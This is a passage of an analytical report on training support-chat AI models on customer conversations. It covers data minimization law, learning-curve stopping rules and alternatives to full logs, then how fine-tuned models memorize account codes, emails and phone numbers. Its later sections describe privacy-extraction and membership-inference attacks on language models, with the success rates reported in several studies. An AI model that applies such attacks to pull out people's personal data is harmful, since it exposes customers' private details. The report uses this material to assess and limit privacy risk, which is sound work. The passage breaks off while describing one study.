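A company can decide how many conversations are enough by measuring how much additional ones improve the model. A learning curve plots a model's error against the amount of training data, and usually falls steeply at first, then levels off. Biega and Finck cite evidence of diminishing returns in machine translation, language modeling, image and speech recognition, and personalized search. They also describe a framework, proposed by Shanmugam and colleagues in 2021, for predicting the curve and using it to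 decide when to stop collecting data.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a billing classifier trained on n transcripts has this error rate:

error = 0.05 + n^(−0.5)

The second term shrinks as the company adds transcripts, but the 0.05 remains however many it adds, perhaps because some messages are too ambiguous for anyone to classify.

| Transcripts | Error rate | Mistakes avoided per 10,000 chats, compared with the row above |
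|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.0% | n/a |
| 100,000 | 5.3% | 68 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1% | 22 |

Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 transcripts prevents three times as many mistakes as increasing it from 100,000 to 1 million. On average, each transcript added in the first increase prevents about thirty times as many mistakes as each one added in the second. Ten thousand is a realistic starting point for a narrow task of this kind, since a model in an OpenAI study discussed in the next section became more accurate after training on about 10,000 bank queries.

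A stopping rule needs a threshold, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one threshold over another. Suppose the company stops once doubling the dataset would cut the error by less than 0.1 percentage points. Doubling n reduces the error by n^(−0.5) − (2n)^(−0.5), or about 0.29 × n^(−0.5), which falls below 0.001 at roughly 86,000 transcripts. With a threshold of 0.01 points, the company would stop at about 8.6 million. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore allows a hundred times as many conversations.

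The choice also depends on the company's size. For a business that handles ten million chats a year, training on a million transcripts instead of 100,000 would avoid about 21,600 mistakes annually. For one that handles 50,000 chats, it would avoid about 108. The larger business has a reasonable argument that the extra data is necessary, though the same number of customers lose privacy either way. Regulators would do better to make each company publish and defend its own threshold than to set one for all of them.

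Biega and Finck report that limiting data may barely affect overall accuracy while hurting some users or groups much more than others. Suppose 1 percent of customers write in Polish, and the classifier learns to handle their messages only from Polish chats, with its error falling along the same curve. With 10,000 transcripts, it has 100 Polish examples and gets 15 percent of those customers' messages wrong. With a million transcripts, it has 10,000 Polish examples and the error falls to 6 percent. The company could reach the same error rate on Polish messages by adding 9,900 Polish chats to its original 10,000 transcripts, and leave about 980,000 other conversations unused.

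The rule works only if there is one task to measure. A general model drafts contracts, explains recipes and translates letters, and each task has its own learning curve, so the developer can always find one that is still falling. The rule therefore limits the use of conversation data much better for the broadband company's bot than for the vendor's general model, for the same reason that a vague purpose makes every transcript look necessary.

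### Other ways to train the rebooking bot

Under recital 39 of the GDPR, a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably fulfill the purpose by other means. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied this principle to data scraped from websites in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft, adopted in July for public consultation, recommends that developers consider synthetic data before they collect anything, define precise criteria for what they collect, and filter out certain categories of data. It expressly excludes an organization's own data, so it doesn't govern support logs, but the same principle applies to them. The broadband company has at least four alternatives to training on Haskell's chat and a million others.

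**Asking customers to opt in.** The company could train only on chats from people who agreed. If 2 percent of a million customers did so, it would have 20,000 transcripts and, on the illustrative curve above, an error rate of 5.7 percent instead of 5.1. The skewed sample would probably do more harm than the smaller size, because people who are angry, hurried or embarrassed are less likely to opt in, and a bot needs practice with them. The company would still have to remove the father's dialysis from Haskell's chat, since she can't consent for him.

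A company can give a model access to its rebooking rules and its engineers' calendar, and have the model consult them while it writes a reply. This technique, called retrieval, needs no training on conversations. When a customer asks for another day, the bot looks up free slots and offers Monday. It still handles the customer's personal data, but for that customer's own request. Without training on past conversations, however, the model doesn't learn from them how customers phrase things or what good agents do when the written rules don't cover a case. The database it searches also has to contain documents rather than old chats, or its replies could include other people's actual messages, as happened with ScatterLab's chatbot Iruda.

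**Using statistics instead of conversations.** Statistics could show that many customers move visits because of medical appointments, and that the bot often fails them by offering only the next working day. A manager can fix that with a new rule. But statistics can't teach a model to write a sympathetic reply, and small counts may identify people. If one customer in a village moved a visit because of dialysis, a table by village and reason would reveal it. Statisticians usually suppress cells that count only a few people, but Staab and colleagues warn that suppression can bias data against underrepresented groups because it removes rare information whether or not that information is sensitive.

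**Inventing transcripts.** Staff could write fictional chats about moving visits. These would contain no customer's data, but they would be tidier than real chats, and few writers would think of a customer who mentions her father's illness halfway through. A model could write thousands more at low cost, but if the company first trains it on real chats, it has already used the data it wanted to avoid using. Staab and colleagues note that a generator trained on a small set is more prone to memorize it, so invented transcripts can put customers' data at risk when real chats are scarce. A later section covers how private such transcripts are.

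None of the four alternatives fully replaces real conversations. The law doesn't require a company to choose an alternative that fails at the job, and CIPL summarizes the EDPB's position as a comparison with less intrusive means that are equally effective. But the company should test the alternatives together, using retrieval for the facts, invented chats for the routine exchanges, and a few thousand opted-in chats for the messy ones. For a bot that rebooks visits, the combination may well perform nearly as well as a model trained on the full log, and a company can't claim that the full log is necessary without running that comparison.

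### The industry's case for large datasets

CIPL is a think tank inside the law firm Hunton, which funds it together with more than 85 member companies and other backers. In December 2025 it published a careful version of the industry's argument on data minimization. It argues that minimization limits data to what is necessary but doesn't require small datasets. A vast collection can be lawful if every item serves a purpose, though even one item can be excessive if nobody needs it. CIPL adds that developers often can't know in advance which data will matter, and that removing data may leave a model unfair to some groups. For example, the makers of a hiring tool may need information about race and gender to correct a bias.

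According to CIPL, the French regulator accepts that minimization doesn't prevent the use of large volumes of data, and the German regulators in Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein say that large datasets may be essential for correcting biased results. Biega and Finck also found a conflict between minimization and fairness, because removing sensitive attributes makes it harder for a company to check how its product treats the people who have them.

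CIPL also proposes a practical five-step test:

1. Define the purpose and how to measure success.
2. Consider less intrusive alternatives and explain why they fall short.
3. Show that the amount of data is necessary, including whether returns flatten.
4. Keep the data only as long as the purpose requires.
5. Assign responsibility and review the decision.

A company that followed these steps honestly would end up with far less than its full log for most narrow tasks. But the passages around the test are looser. CIPL writes that companies may process personal data only when it is "essential, not merely useful", but also that "data that initially appears unnecessary may become essential". The second statement is true of nearly all data, so a company could use it to justify keeping all its transcripts forever. CIPL also says that minimization permits additional data when the benefit outweighs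 the risk. That balancing belongs to the legitimate interest test, and a company reaches it only after showing that the data is necessary.

The UK's ICO rejects processing data just because it might be useful later, according to CIPL's summary. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, says that more data doesn't automatically improve a model. It wants developers to use personal data only when alternatives such as synthetic or anonymized data can't serve the purpose, and EDPS (2025) guidance pairs specific minimization risks in AI with technical measures against them. The French regulator refused a drug company the records of every active patient at the medical centers in a prostate cancer study, finding the request disproportionate because most of those patients didn't have the disease.

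CIPL's argument about fairness is sound, but it supports only targeted collection. If the bot serves Polish speakers badly, the company needs more chats in Polish. It does not need the code 7316. CIPL itself accepts that every data point must serve a purpose, and that requirement excludes the code however large the dataset is. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Max Schrems of noyb warns that under the proposed EU changes, everything people have ever typed into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". This overstates what the Council's text would allow, since that text keeps the balancing test, but it would fairly describe a rule that treated data as necessary because it might prove useful one day.

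It is harder to judge how strictly regulators apply the principle in private. In September, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, and companies bring their plans to the regulator before launch. In its announcement, *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026), the regulator counts about 180 AI products and services from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It says it secured significant improvements in data minimization, among other areas, and that most engagements ended in recommendations. The regulator doesn't say in the announcement how much less data any company used as a result.

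LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it would start training generative models on its European members' data that November (DPC, 2025). The regulator reviewed the paperwork, identified risks and made recommendations. *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, says that both LinkedIn and Meta had to introduce minimization measures and protections for under-18s. Early review can remove data before a model has learned from it, which a fine years later cannot do. But a broadband company with a million support chats learns little from such a review about how many it can justify using.

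### Keeping raw logs after training

Once the bot works, the company has to decide how long to keep the transcripts. Under storage limitation, the answer depends on the purpose, which is difficult to apply to training because training has no clear end. CIPL argues that developers may need old training data to retrain a model, correct a bias or keep a model robust, and that rigid deletion rules could make models worse. It accepts that companies should document why they keep each category of data and for how long. The French regulator also allows long retention of training data if the company justifies it and secures the data.

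These reasons justify keeping a training set, not the raw log. To retrain the rebooking bot, the company needs the cleaned version of Haskell's chat, with the invented name and without 7316. It may need the original for a few months in case she disputes what the agent promised, but that is a customer service purpose with its own deadline. The company also needs a small set of test chats and a record of which conversations went into which model, because without that record it would struggle to answer a customer who later asks for deletion. None of these uses requires storing her account code for years.

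Age also weakens the case for keeping logs. Biega and Finck point to simulations of recommendation systems in which keeping only recent data worked well, partly because people's preferences change. The same probably holds for customer support, where prices, equipment and rules change, so a chat from 2016 may teach the bot an answer that is now wrong. A company can test this by training once on the last two years of chats and once on all of them, then comparing the errors. If the older chats don't reduce errors, the company has no training reason to keep them.

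Regulators have punished companies for processing data after its purpose had ended. In 2020 the Spanish authority fined a bank that was still processing a customer's data sixteen years after the relationship had ended. For scraped data, the EDPB lists deletion or anonymization as soon as possible among the measures that help a developer pass the balancing test. For support logs, that would mean deleting the raw transcript once the company has made the training copy and the complaint period has passed.

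## How models memorize personal details that appear only a few times

If the broadband company trains on more of Haskell's chat than its purpose requires, the harm to her depends partly on whether the model memorizes her details. Memorizing means retaining something specific to her chat, beyond the patterns all the chats share. An account code is the clearest example because nothing else in a transcript predicts it.

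### How a code gets into the weights

Suppose the company trains without a mask, so the loss on Haskell's code starts at the 13.3 bits calculated earlier. If each digit is one token, the model at first gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 at each of the four positions.

Each training step pushes a candidate digit's score in proportion to the gap between its target (1 for the true digit, 0 for the others) and the probability the model gave it. At the first position, the model gave each digit a probability of 0.1, so the push on the score for 7 is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 upward, and the push on each of the other nine is 0.1 downward. The scores depend on the preceding text, so the step strengthens the connection between that text, including the name Haskell, and the digit 7.

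If repeated training steps raise the probability of each correct digit in a four-digit code to 0.5, the total loss on the code falls to 4 bits, and the model writes the whole code one time in 16 when it continues the same text. At 0.9 per digit, the loss is 0.6 bits and the model writes the whole code about two times in three.

Thousands of customers write "engineer" shortly after "move my", so training on their chats changes the model's weights in the same way, and the resulting weights reveal almost nothing about any one customer. Account codes differ between customers, so training on them changes the weights in conflicting ways. The model can learn to predict Haskell's code, 7316, only by linking it to something specific to Haskell's chat.

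Savine (2024) points out in *AI Safety* that the theoretical optimum of the training objective is a model that has memorized the next token after every prefix in the training set. Very large datasets keep models far from that optimum, but fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and developers often train on them for several epochs, or complete passes through the data.

A single training step usually changes the weights only slightly, and later steps on other people's chats can undo the change. A detail should therefore be more likely to stay in the weights if it recurs, if the steps are large, or if little training follows it. A detail also changes the weights less when the model already predicts it well, so one that the model can copy from a few lines earlier should be memorized less strongly.

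### Whether accuracy requires memorization

A company could defend some memorization if its model needed it to work well. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that models need to memorize to work well on some classification problems.

Take a classifier that sorts support messages by type. Most messages belong to a few common kinds, but there is a long tail of unusual ones, such as a customer whose home alarm stops working whenever the broadband does. A training set may contain exactly one of these. If the rest of the data gives no clue to the right label, the classifier can handle the next such customer only by memorizing the label of that one example. Feldman defines memorization as a difference:

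mem = Pr[label correct after training with the example] − Pr[label correct after training without it]

If a classifier labels the alarm message correctly 95 percent of the time when trained on that message and 10 percent of the time otherwise, the score is 0.85. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

The benefit of memorizing a single example depends on how common that kind of message is. In a training set of n messages, a kind that makes up about 1 in n of all messages will probably come up again, and memorizing its one example helps with the whole kind. If the kind is far rarer, memorizing the example brings no significant benefit. Both kinds appear only once in the training data, so the algorithm can't tell them apart and has to memorize both to get the benefit.

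Feldman estimates how much error a model adds by not fitting rare examples. If 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds, and the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, about 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their kind. Each of these examples that a model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of training examples. With ten possible labels, a model that fits none of these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible algorithm, which is about 15 percent.

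Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang's experiments on image datasets supported the theory, since removing the memorized examples significantly lowered accuracy. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites similar evidence from language tasks but says it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

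The argument doesn't extend to 7316. The code could only help with one customer, Haskell, and when she contacts the company again, the agent checks it against her account. In Feldman's terms the code is an outlier, and memorizing it gains nothing. His theorem is also about memorizing labels. A classifier can memorize that an odd message belongs under "rebooking" without storing the customer's words, although Feldman notes that neural networks do memorize much more than labels.

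Details are a harder case when nobody can judge their usefulness from one example. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown et al., 2020) describes prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate algorithm must encode nearly all the information about many of its training examples, including information irrelevant to the task. In one, the members of a group share a few features and differ at random in the rest. A single member isn't enough to determine which features the group shares, so the algorithm has to keep them all. Likewise, if only one customer has reported a rare router fault and mentioned an amber light, a firmware version and a thunderstorm, any of the three could help identify the next case.

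Brown and colleagues say the result depends on examples that mix useful and irrelevant information, and on an algorithm that can't tell them apart. With account codes, the company has the knowledge the algorithm lacks. It issued 7316 and knows what its codes look like, so it can remove them before training. The father's dialysis is less clear-cut, because a bot could reasonably learn that people with a sick relative need a flexible date. But the bot could learn that just as well from "a relative is having treatment", with no connection to Haskell.

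Companies can also use the theorem to argue against training on fewer conversations. As the training set grows, a model needs less example-specific information to reach a given accuracy, because the algorithm sees enough members of each group to learn what they share. This is a reason to include more chats about rare faults, but it doesn't justify keeping the names and codes in them. Under data minimization, companies must assess the need for those details separately.

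### Measuring memorization in bits

Researchers often test memorization with canaries, invented secrets that they place in training data so that they can measure later how well the model recalls them. Waiting for the model to recite the secret would miss weaker traces. Instead, they have the model score every possible secret, sort the candidates from most to least likely, and note where the true one lands. Exposure converts that rank into bits:

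exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

For a four-digit code there are 10,000 candidates.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 |
| 10 | 9.97 |
| 100 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

Each additional bit of exposure halves the code's rank. A model that was never trained on the code ranks it at random among the 10,000 possibilities, so it lands in the top 5,000 half the time and the median exposure without memorization is about 1 bit. At an exposure of 6.64 bits, someone who tried the model's 100 top-ranked codes would find the right one, while a blind guesser with 100 tries would have a 1 percent chance.

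Exposure measures a secret's rank and does not directly measure how often the model will write it. A four-digit code can rank first with a probability of only 0.1 percent if the other 9,999 are each less likely. The maximum exposure also grows with the number of candidates, so an exposure of 13 is close to the maximum for a four-digit code but far below it for a bank card number.

### OpenAI's canary experiments

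In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (October 2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when a model can copy a secret from its input. They fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on Banking77, a public collection of bank customers' queries labeled by what the customer wants. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples raised the model's accuracy on new queries from 56.1 to 93.1 percent, so it was learning a useful task along with any secrets.

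The researchers made 64 canaries by adding an invented customer name and a four-digit request reference to some queries. They trained the model to reply with the label, the name and the reference, and computed the loss only on that reply. The customer's message also contained the reference in one version and had "[redacted]" in its place in the other. They varied how many times each canary appeared, replacing ordinary queries to keep the total number of examples the same. After training, they hid the reference from the input and ranked it among all 10,000 codes.

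| Reference in the training input | Appearances | Median exposure | Corresponding rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No canaries in training | 0 | 0.98 | about 5,070 |
| Visible | 4 | 0.99 | about 5,030 |
| Visible | 64 | 1.18 | about 4,410 |
| Redacted | 4 | 3.95 | about 650 |
| Redacted | 8 | 8.90 | about 21 |
| Redacted | 16 | 13.29 | 1 |

Training the model 64 times to write a code that was visible in the input left almost no trace of the code. When the code was missing from the input, 16 appearances were enough for the median exposure to reach its maximum. The models trained on visible codes learned to copy instead, and they reproduced the new code every time the researchers put a different one in the input.

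The contrast held in other settings. When Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, was trained on questions about financial tables, its median exposure was 0.87 even after each visible reference had appeared 512 times. With redacted references, median exposure rose from 2.46 at 16 appearances to the maximum at 32. The number of appearances needed for memorization therefore depends on the model and the task, so a company can't treat 16 as a general safety limit. Disguising the code in the input, for example by writing it in binary, generally gave results between the two extremes, presumably because decoding it was harder than copying it and left some loss for memorization to remove.

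Haskell's email address fits the visible condition because she types it in the chat and the agent repeats it. These results suggest that fine-tuning on the agent's replies would leave little trace of the address in the model. The redacted condition is probably more common than it sounds. For example, an agent might copy a customer's street address from the account screen into a confirmation, where it can't be predicted from the rest of the chat. A company could also create this condition by accident if it scrubbed personal details from customers' messages but left them in the agents' replies. For memorization, that would be worse for customers than scrubbing neither.

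#### When the code appears

The researchers used redacted inputs and showed each canary eight times, with all eight appearances confined to the first, middle or last fifth of training. They did this with a constant learning rate and with one that decayed toward zero. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights.

| Where the eight appearances fell | Median exposure, constant learning rate | Median exposure, decaying learning rate |
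|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

At a constant learning rate, the model memorizes late canaries most strongly, probably because little training follows to overwrite them. With a decaying rate, the last updates are so small that the model barely learns the codes in late canaries. The two schedules also had different peak rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decay. Still, a company that trains on its transcripts in date order at a constant rate would probably expose its most recent customers most, and their addresses and codes are the most likely to still be valid.

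How well a model memorizes a secret also depends on the other secrets in its training data. When all 64 canary codes appeared four times each, their median exposure was 3.95. When the researchers trained the model on a mix of codes that appeared 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, the median for the four-appearance codes rose to 13.29. The mixed runs contained 1,856 canary examples, compared with 256 when every code appeared four times, so the increase could come from the total number of canary examples rather than from any interaction between the codes.

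One possible explanation is that the model learns from the frequent canaries that a code goes with a name, and then picks up rare pairs faster. A small follow-up with the email-rewriting task offered little support for this. Adding 512 different canaries that each appeared once didn't raise the exposure of the original ones, but adding 64 that each appeared eight times did. The follow-up was a single training run, and Schwarzschild and colleagues don't rule the explanation out. Whatever the cause, Haskell's risk depends partly on what other customers' chats contain, so nobody can assess it from her transcript alone.

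The secrets in these experiments were random codes, which are easy to rank, and Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that abstract facts about a person may behave differently. Her father's dialysis is such a fact. The researchers also tested only a few ways of asking for the secret, and they warn against treating the low exposure of visible codes as a privacy guarantee.

### Phone numbers and patients' names

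Real personal details can be recovered after far fewer repetitions. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two small models on publicly released emails from Enron, a collapsed American energy company. The training set held 14,500 background emails and 2,000 target emails containing a phone number. Of the targets, 1,000 appeared once, and 250 each appeared two, three, four and five times. They then gave each model the text just before a phone number and checked whether its most likely continuation was exactly that number.

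| Appearances of the email | Numbers recovered from Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Numbers recovered from Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 37.6% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 65.2% |
| 5 | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Even among numbers that appeared once, about a third were recovered from Llama-3.2-1B and nearly half from Qwen-2.5-1.5B. But Al Sahili and colleagues trained for three epochs, so each model processed an unduplicated email three times and one with five copies fifteen times. They also report no recovery rate for the models before fine-tuning. Enron's emails have been on the public web for years, so some of the numbers may already have been in the weights. Some may also have appeared in the signatures of other emails in the set. The rise in recovery from one appearance to five is therefore stronger evidence of memorization than the rate at one appearance.

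The attacker also needs the text that precedes the number. For a support log, the attacker could be a former employee with a partly redacted transcript. A stranger who knows only Haskell's name would have a harder time, and the next section covers what attackers have recovered with less information.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied details that appear only in the input, where no training loss is computed on them. They used German medical records from a Munich university hospital and a set of synthetic financial documents. The largest medical task used about 26,000 discharge summaries. The model read each summary and wrote a follow-up care plan for the patient. The researchers masked names in the plans, so the model was never trained to produce them.

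The names could still affect the weights as context. For instance, a surgeon's name might help predict which check-ups the plan includes. Fine-tuning made the model more confident about names in the records. But when given the 50 tokens before a name, the one-billion-parameter Llama model produced the exact name in only one case, the same as before fine-tuning. When the researchers also supplied the first letter, the count rose from 25 to 91 in one training run, but the average over five runs was about 46, with wide variation.

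Szep and colleagues then compared how often each name occurred in the records with how often the model produced it. The fitted slope was 0.047, or roughly one extra extraction for every 21 extra occurrences, and frequency explained less than 24 percent of the variation (R² = 0.237). They suspect that a name's context and its usefulness to the task matter more than frequency. Names in document headers were among the most frequent but did not help with the task, and the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

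Some of Szep and colleagues' larger counts are weaker evidence of memorization than they seem. In one test, they used a prompt that described a data recovery task and counted any name in the output that occurred anywhere in the records, allowing for small spelling differences. The fine-tuned model produced 17,725 distinct names, and the original model, which had not been trained on the hospital's files, produced 17,282. Most of the matches are probably common German names, and fine-tuning could account for only the difference of about 440. Szep and colleagues also compared four ways of reducing such leaks, which this report discusses later, along with deletion.

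### Why the studies disagree about repetition

Repetition sharply increased recovery in the Enron experiment but explained little of it in the hospital records. In OpenAI's experiments, the effect was large or small depending on the input. The studies differed in what was repeated and how the models were trained on it.

| Study | Where the detail appeared | What repeated | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
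| Schwarzschild and colleagues, visible code | Input and reply | The whole example | Almost none, even at 64 appearances |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, redacted code | Reply only | The whole example | Maximum median exposure by 16 |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | Running text of an email | The whole email | Recovery of 33.5% rising to 73.6%, and 44.8% to 94.4% |
| Szep and colleagues | Input only | The name, across different records | Weak |

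The loss accounts for much of the difference. The Enron models were presumably trained to predict the phone numbers from text that gave no clue to them, as in OpenAI's redacted condition, so each further appearance pushed the weights toward the same digits. In the visible condition, copying had already removed the loss, and in the hospital experiment there was no loss on the names. Repetition multiplies the push from a single appearance, so when that push is close to zero, even 64 appearances have very little effect.

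The text around a detail also matters. Al Sahili and colleagues repeated entire emails, so the same words always preceded the same number, and each repetition strengthened a single association. A doctor's name that occurs in 200 discharge summaries follows 200 different passages. The model learns the general pattern that the name is common in this hospital, but it may be no better at producing the name after any particular passage. The hospital study counts those 200 occurrences as repetition, although an attack that starts from one passage benefits little from the other 199.

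None of the three studies varied the loss and the surrounding text together, so this explanation rests on comparing separate experiments that used different models and measures of success. It still helps the broadband company identify which repetitions to worry about. Haskell's name appearing in ten unrelated chats is a smaller risk than the system pasting one confirmation message containing her street address into ten follow-up tickets. Extra epochs also count as repetitions, as does retraining last quarter's model on a log that still includes last quarter's chats.

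A company can check its own pipeline with canaries, but the result can depend on which canaries it chooses. If it plants codes only in places where the customer and the agent both type them, it will probably measure an exposure near 1 and conclude that its model memorizes nothing. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden, and replaced by another secret, and reporting when the canaries appeared in training. A support desk's test should include details that only the agent typed.

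## How much personal data attackers have recovered from models

A company that plants canaries knows each secret, so it can check how highly the model ranks it against other possible values. An attacker has to extract a detail without already knowing it, then work out whether it is real. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the model has stored nothing.

### What attackers know and what they want

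An attacker who knows nothing about the training data can only collect whatever personal details the model happens to write. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, call this an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one person's details and starts with at least that person's name. Some attackers also have the text around the missing detail, such as a leaked chat with the account code blacked out. In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and wants to know whether it was in the training data.

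Researchers score these attacks differently, and each score can overstate the leak for a different reason.

| Attacker starts with | Attacker seeks | What researchers count | What can inflate the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Anyone's details | Details in the output that match the training data | Invented details that only look real, if nobody checks them |
| A name | That person's details | How often the right answer is among a fixed number of guesses | Details that anyone could guess from the name |
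| Surrounding text | The detail that belongs there | Exact reproductions | Details the model writes in any context |
| A complete record | Whether the model trained on it | How well a score separates training records from others | Visible differences between the two sets of records |

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes 63 runs of untargeted attacks on three open models that had trained on the Enron emails. In one setting, the mid-sized model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, wrote an average of 1,632 different strings per run that looked like email addresses, but only 27 were real addresses from its training data. Of 939 phone numbers, 15 were real. Counting every address in the output would have overstated the leak about sixtyfold. The runs still recovered 2,934 real addresses and phone numbers in total, and an attacker can check whether an email address is real by writing to it.

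Knowing real training text barely helped these untargeted attacks. GPT-Neo-1.3B produced 163 real addresses per run when it continued training text and 172 when it continued a generic opening. For the larger GPT-J-6B, the figures were 413 and 374. Surrounding text matters much more when the attacker wants one person's details.

A model may also reveal correct personal data that it didn't learn in training. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) separates what a model has memorized from what it receives while it answers, such as retrieved documents and earlier messages, and counts only the first as a training leak. If the broadband company's bot reveals Haskell's email address because the software handed it her account record, the company has to fix the software, since retraining the model without her chat wouldn't help.

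### One person's details from medical and legal chats

Furukawa and Oprea's experiment most closely resembles the broadband company's plan. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit and used a language model to extend each one into a conversation with several turns. The added turns contained tasks that call for personal details, such as editing an email to a doctor, finding a nearby clinic or drafting a court filing. The details belonged to invented people, so the models couldn't have learned them in pretraining.

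The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, and kept the version from the fifth epoch, which performed best on held-out conversations. Their attacker could query the model and see the probabilities it gave to tokens, but couldn't read its weights. They ran the same attack on the model before fine-tuning, to see how often it would find the right answer without any access to the chats. With only the person's name, the right answer was among 50 guesses this often:

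| Detail | Medical, before | Medical, after | Legal, before | Legal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% | 6.1% | 14.9% |
| City of residence | 11.1% | 15.7% | 30.4% | 36.0% |
| Date of birth | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the success rate for email addresses. The model could already guess some of them before fine-tuning because people often build an address from their name. The legal chats had a higher concentration of a few common cities, which explains the high success rate for cities before fine-tuning. The success rate for dates of birth was close to chance, since sixty years contain about 22,000 dates and 50 random guesses would include the right one about 0.2 percent of the time.

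Fifty guesses is realistic for a fraudster, who can send the same message to 50 addresses, but generous for someone guessing account codes, because a company should lock the account after a few wrong ones. With five guesses, the success rate for medical email addresses was 4.6 percent after fine-tuning and 2.5 percent before.

The rates also depend on the attack method. A standard sampling method found the medical email address within 50 guesses 4.0 percent of the time. Furukawa and Oprea's method, which searches more widely, reached 15.9 percent on the same model. A better method might find more, so a low result from one attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

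#### What extra knowledge adds

An attacker who had the whole conversation with the personal details removed recovered the email address in 20.8 percent of medical cases, the city in 22.6 percent and the date of birth in 2.6 percent. An attacker who knew only the name, the general subject and the usual format of the conversations recovered email addresses and cities about as often, in 21.1 and 22.3 percent of cases. This is worrying for support desks, because anyone can learn the format of their chats by contacting them once.

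#### Larger models and Gemini

Larger models leaked more. Furukawa and Oprea gave the attacker a short summary of the person's problem and compared how often the attacker succeeded within five guesses before and after fine-tuning. For email addresses, fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 0.6 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but raised it by 4.8 points in the 7-billion version and 13.8 points in the 14-billion version. Size wasn't the only factor, since DeepSeek-LLM-7B leaked far less than Qwen and Llama models of similar size.

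The trend may not hold for details that only customers type. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on hospital records in which names appeared only in the input. The one-billion-weight model produced more names after fine-tuning, but the eight-billion-weight model produced 83 before and 48 after. Someone who counted only after fine-tuning would have attributed names to the hospital's data that the larger model could already produce.

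Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model that outsiders can use only through an API. The API limits the attack because it returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely next tokens. With only a name and 50 guesses, they still found the email address in 13.2 percent of medical cases, up from 5.5 percent before fine-tuning, and the city in 8.1 percent, up from 2.9 percent. A company that fine-tunes a commercial model on its chats can't assume that keeping the weights secret protects its customers.

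#### How far the result applies to real logs

Furukawa and Oprea put the personal details in the chatbot's replies because they computed the loss only on those replies. In real support logs, some details appear only in the customer's messages. Haskell's email address appears in the agent's reply, but only she typed 7316 and mentioned the dialysis. The experiment therefore covers details that agents repeat or look up, and it probably overstates the risk for details that customers mention once and agents ignore.

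It also conflicts somewhat with OpenAI's finding that models barely memorize a code they can copy from the input. At least some of the medical and legal tasks included the detail in the input, as when a user asked for corrections to a draft email. Repetition may explain part of the difference, since Furukawa and Oprea assigned several conversations to the same invented person. Other tasks may have required the model to write a detail it couldn't copy.

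Another explanation is that the model learned what addresses in the dataset usually look like. If most of the invented addresses followed the same pattern, fine-tuning would improve the model's guesses even for people whose chats it had never processed. Comparing the model with the original can't distinguish this from memorizing individuals. A company could check by running the same attack on customers whose chats it had left out of training. If the attack found their addresses equally often, the model would have learned the general pattern, which is much less of a problem than learning Haskell's address.

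The near-zero result for dates of birth fits this explanation, because a date of birth can't be worked out from a name. It also fits the simpler possibility that the model memorized dates poorly. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to think that a stranger with only Haskell's name could get 7316 from the support bot.

### Exact details from 500 documents

In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) tested whether an attacker who has the text just before an email address or phone number could recover it from Pythia, a family of open models. The models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, so Maricato knew their training data. The test used 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. For each document, the model wrote 32 continuations of the text before the address or number, and Maricato checked whether any contained it exactly.

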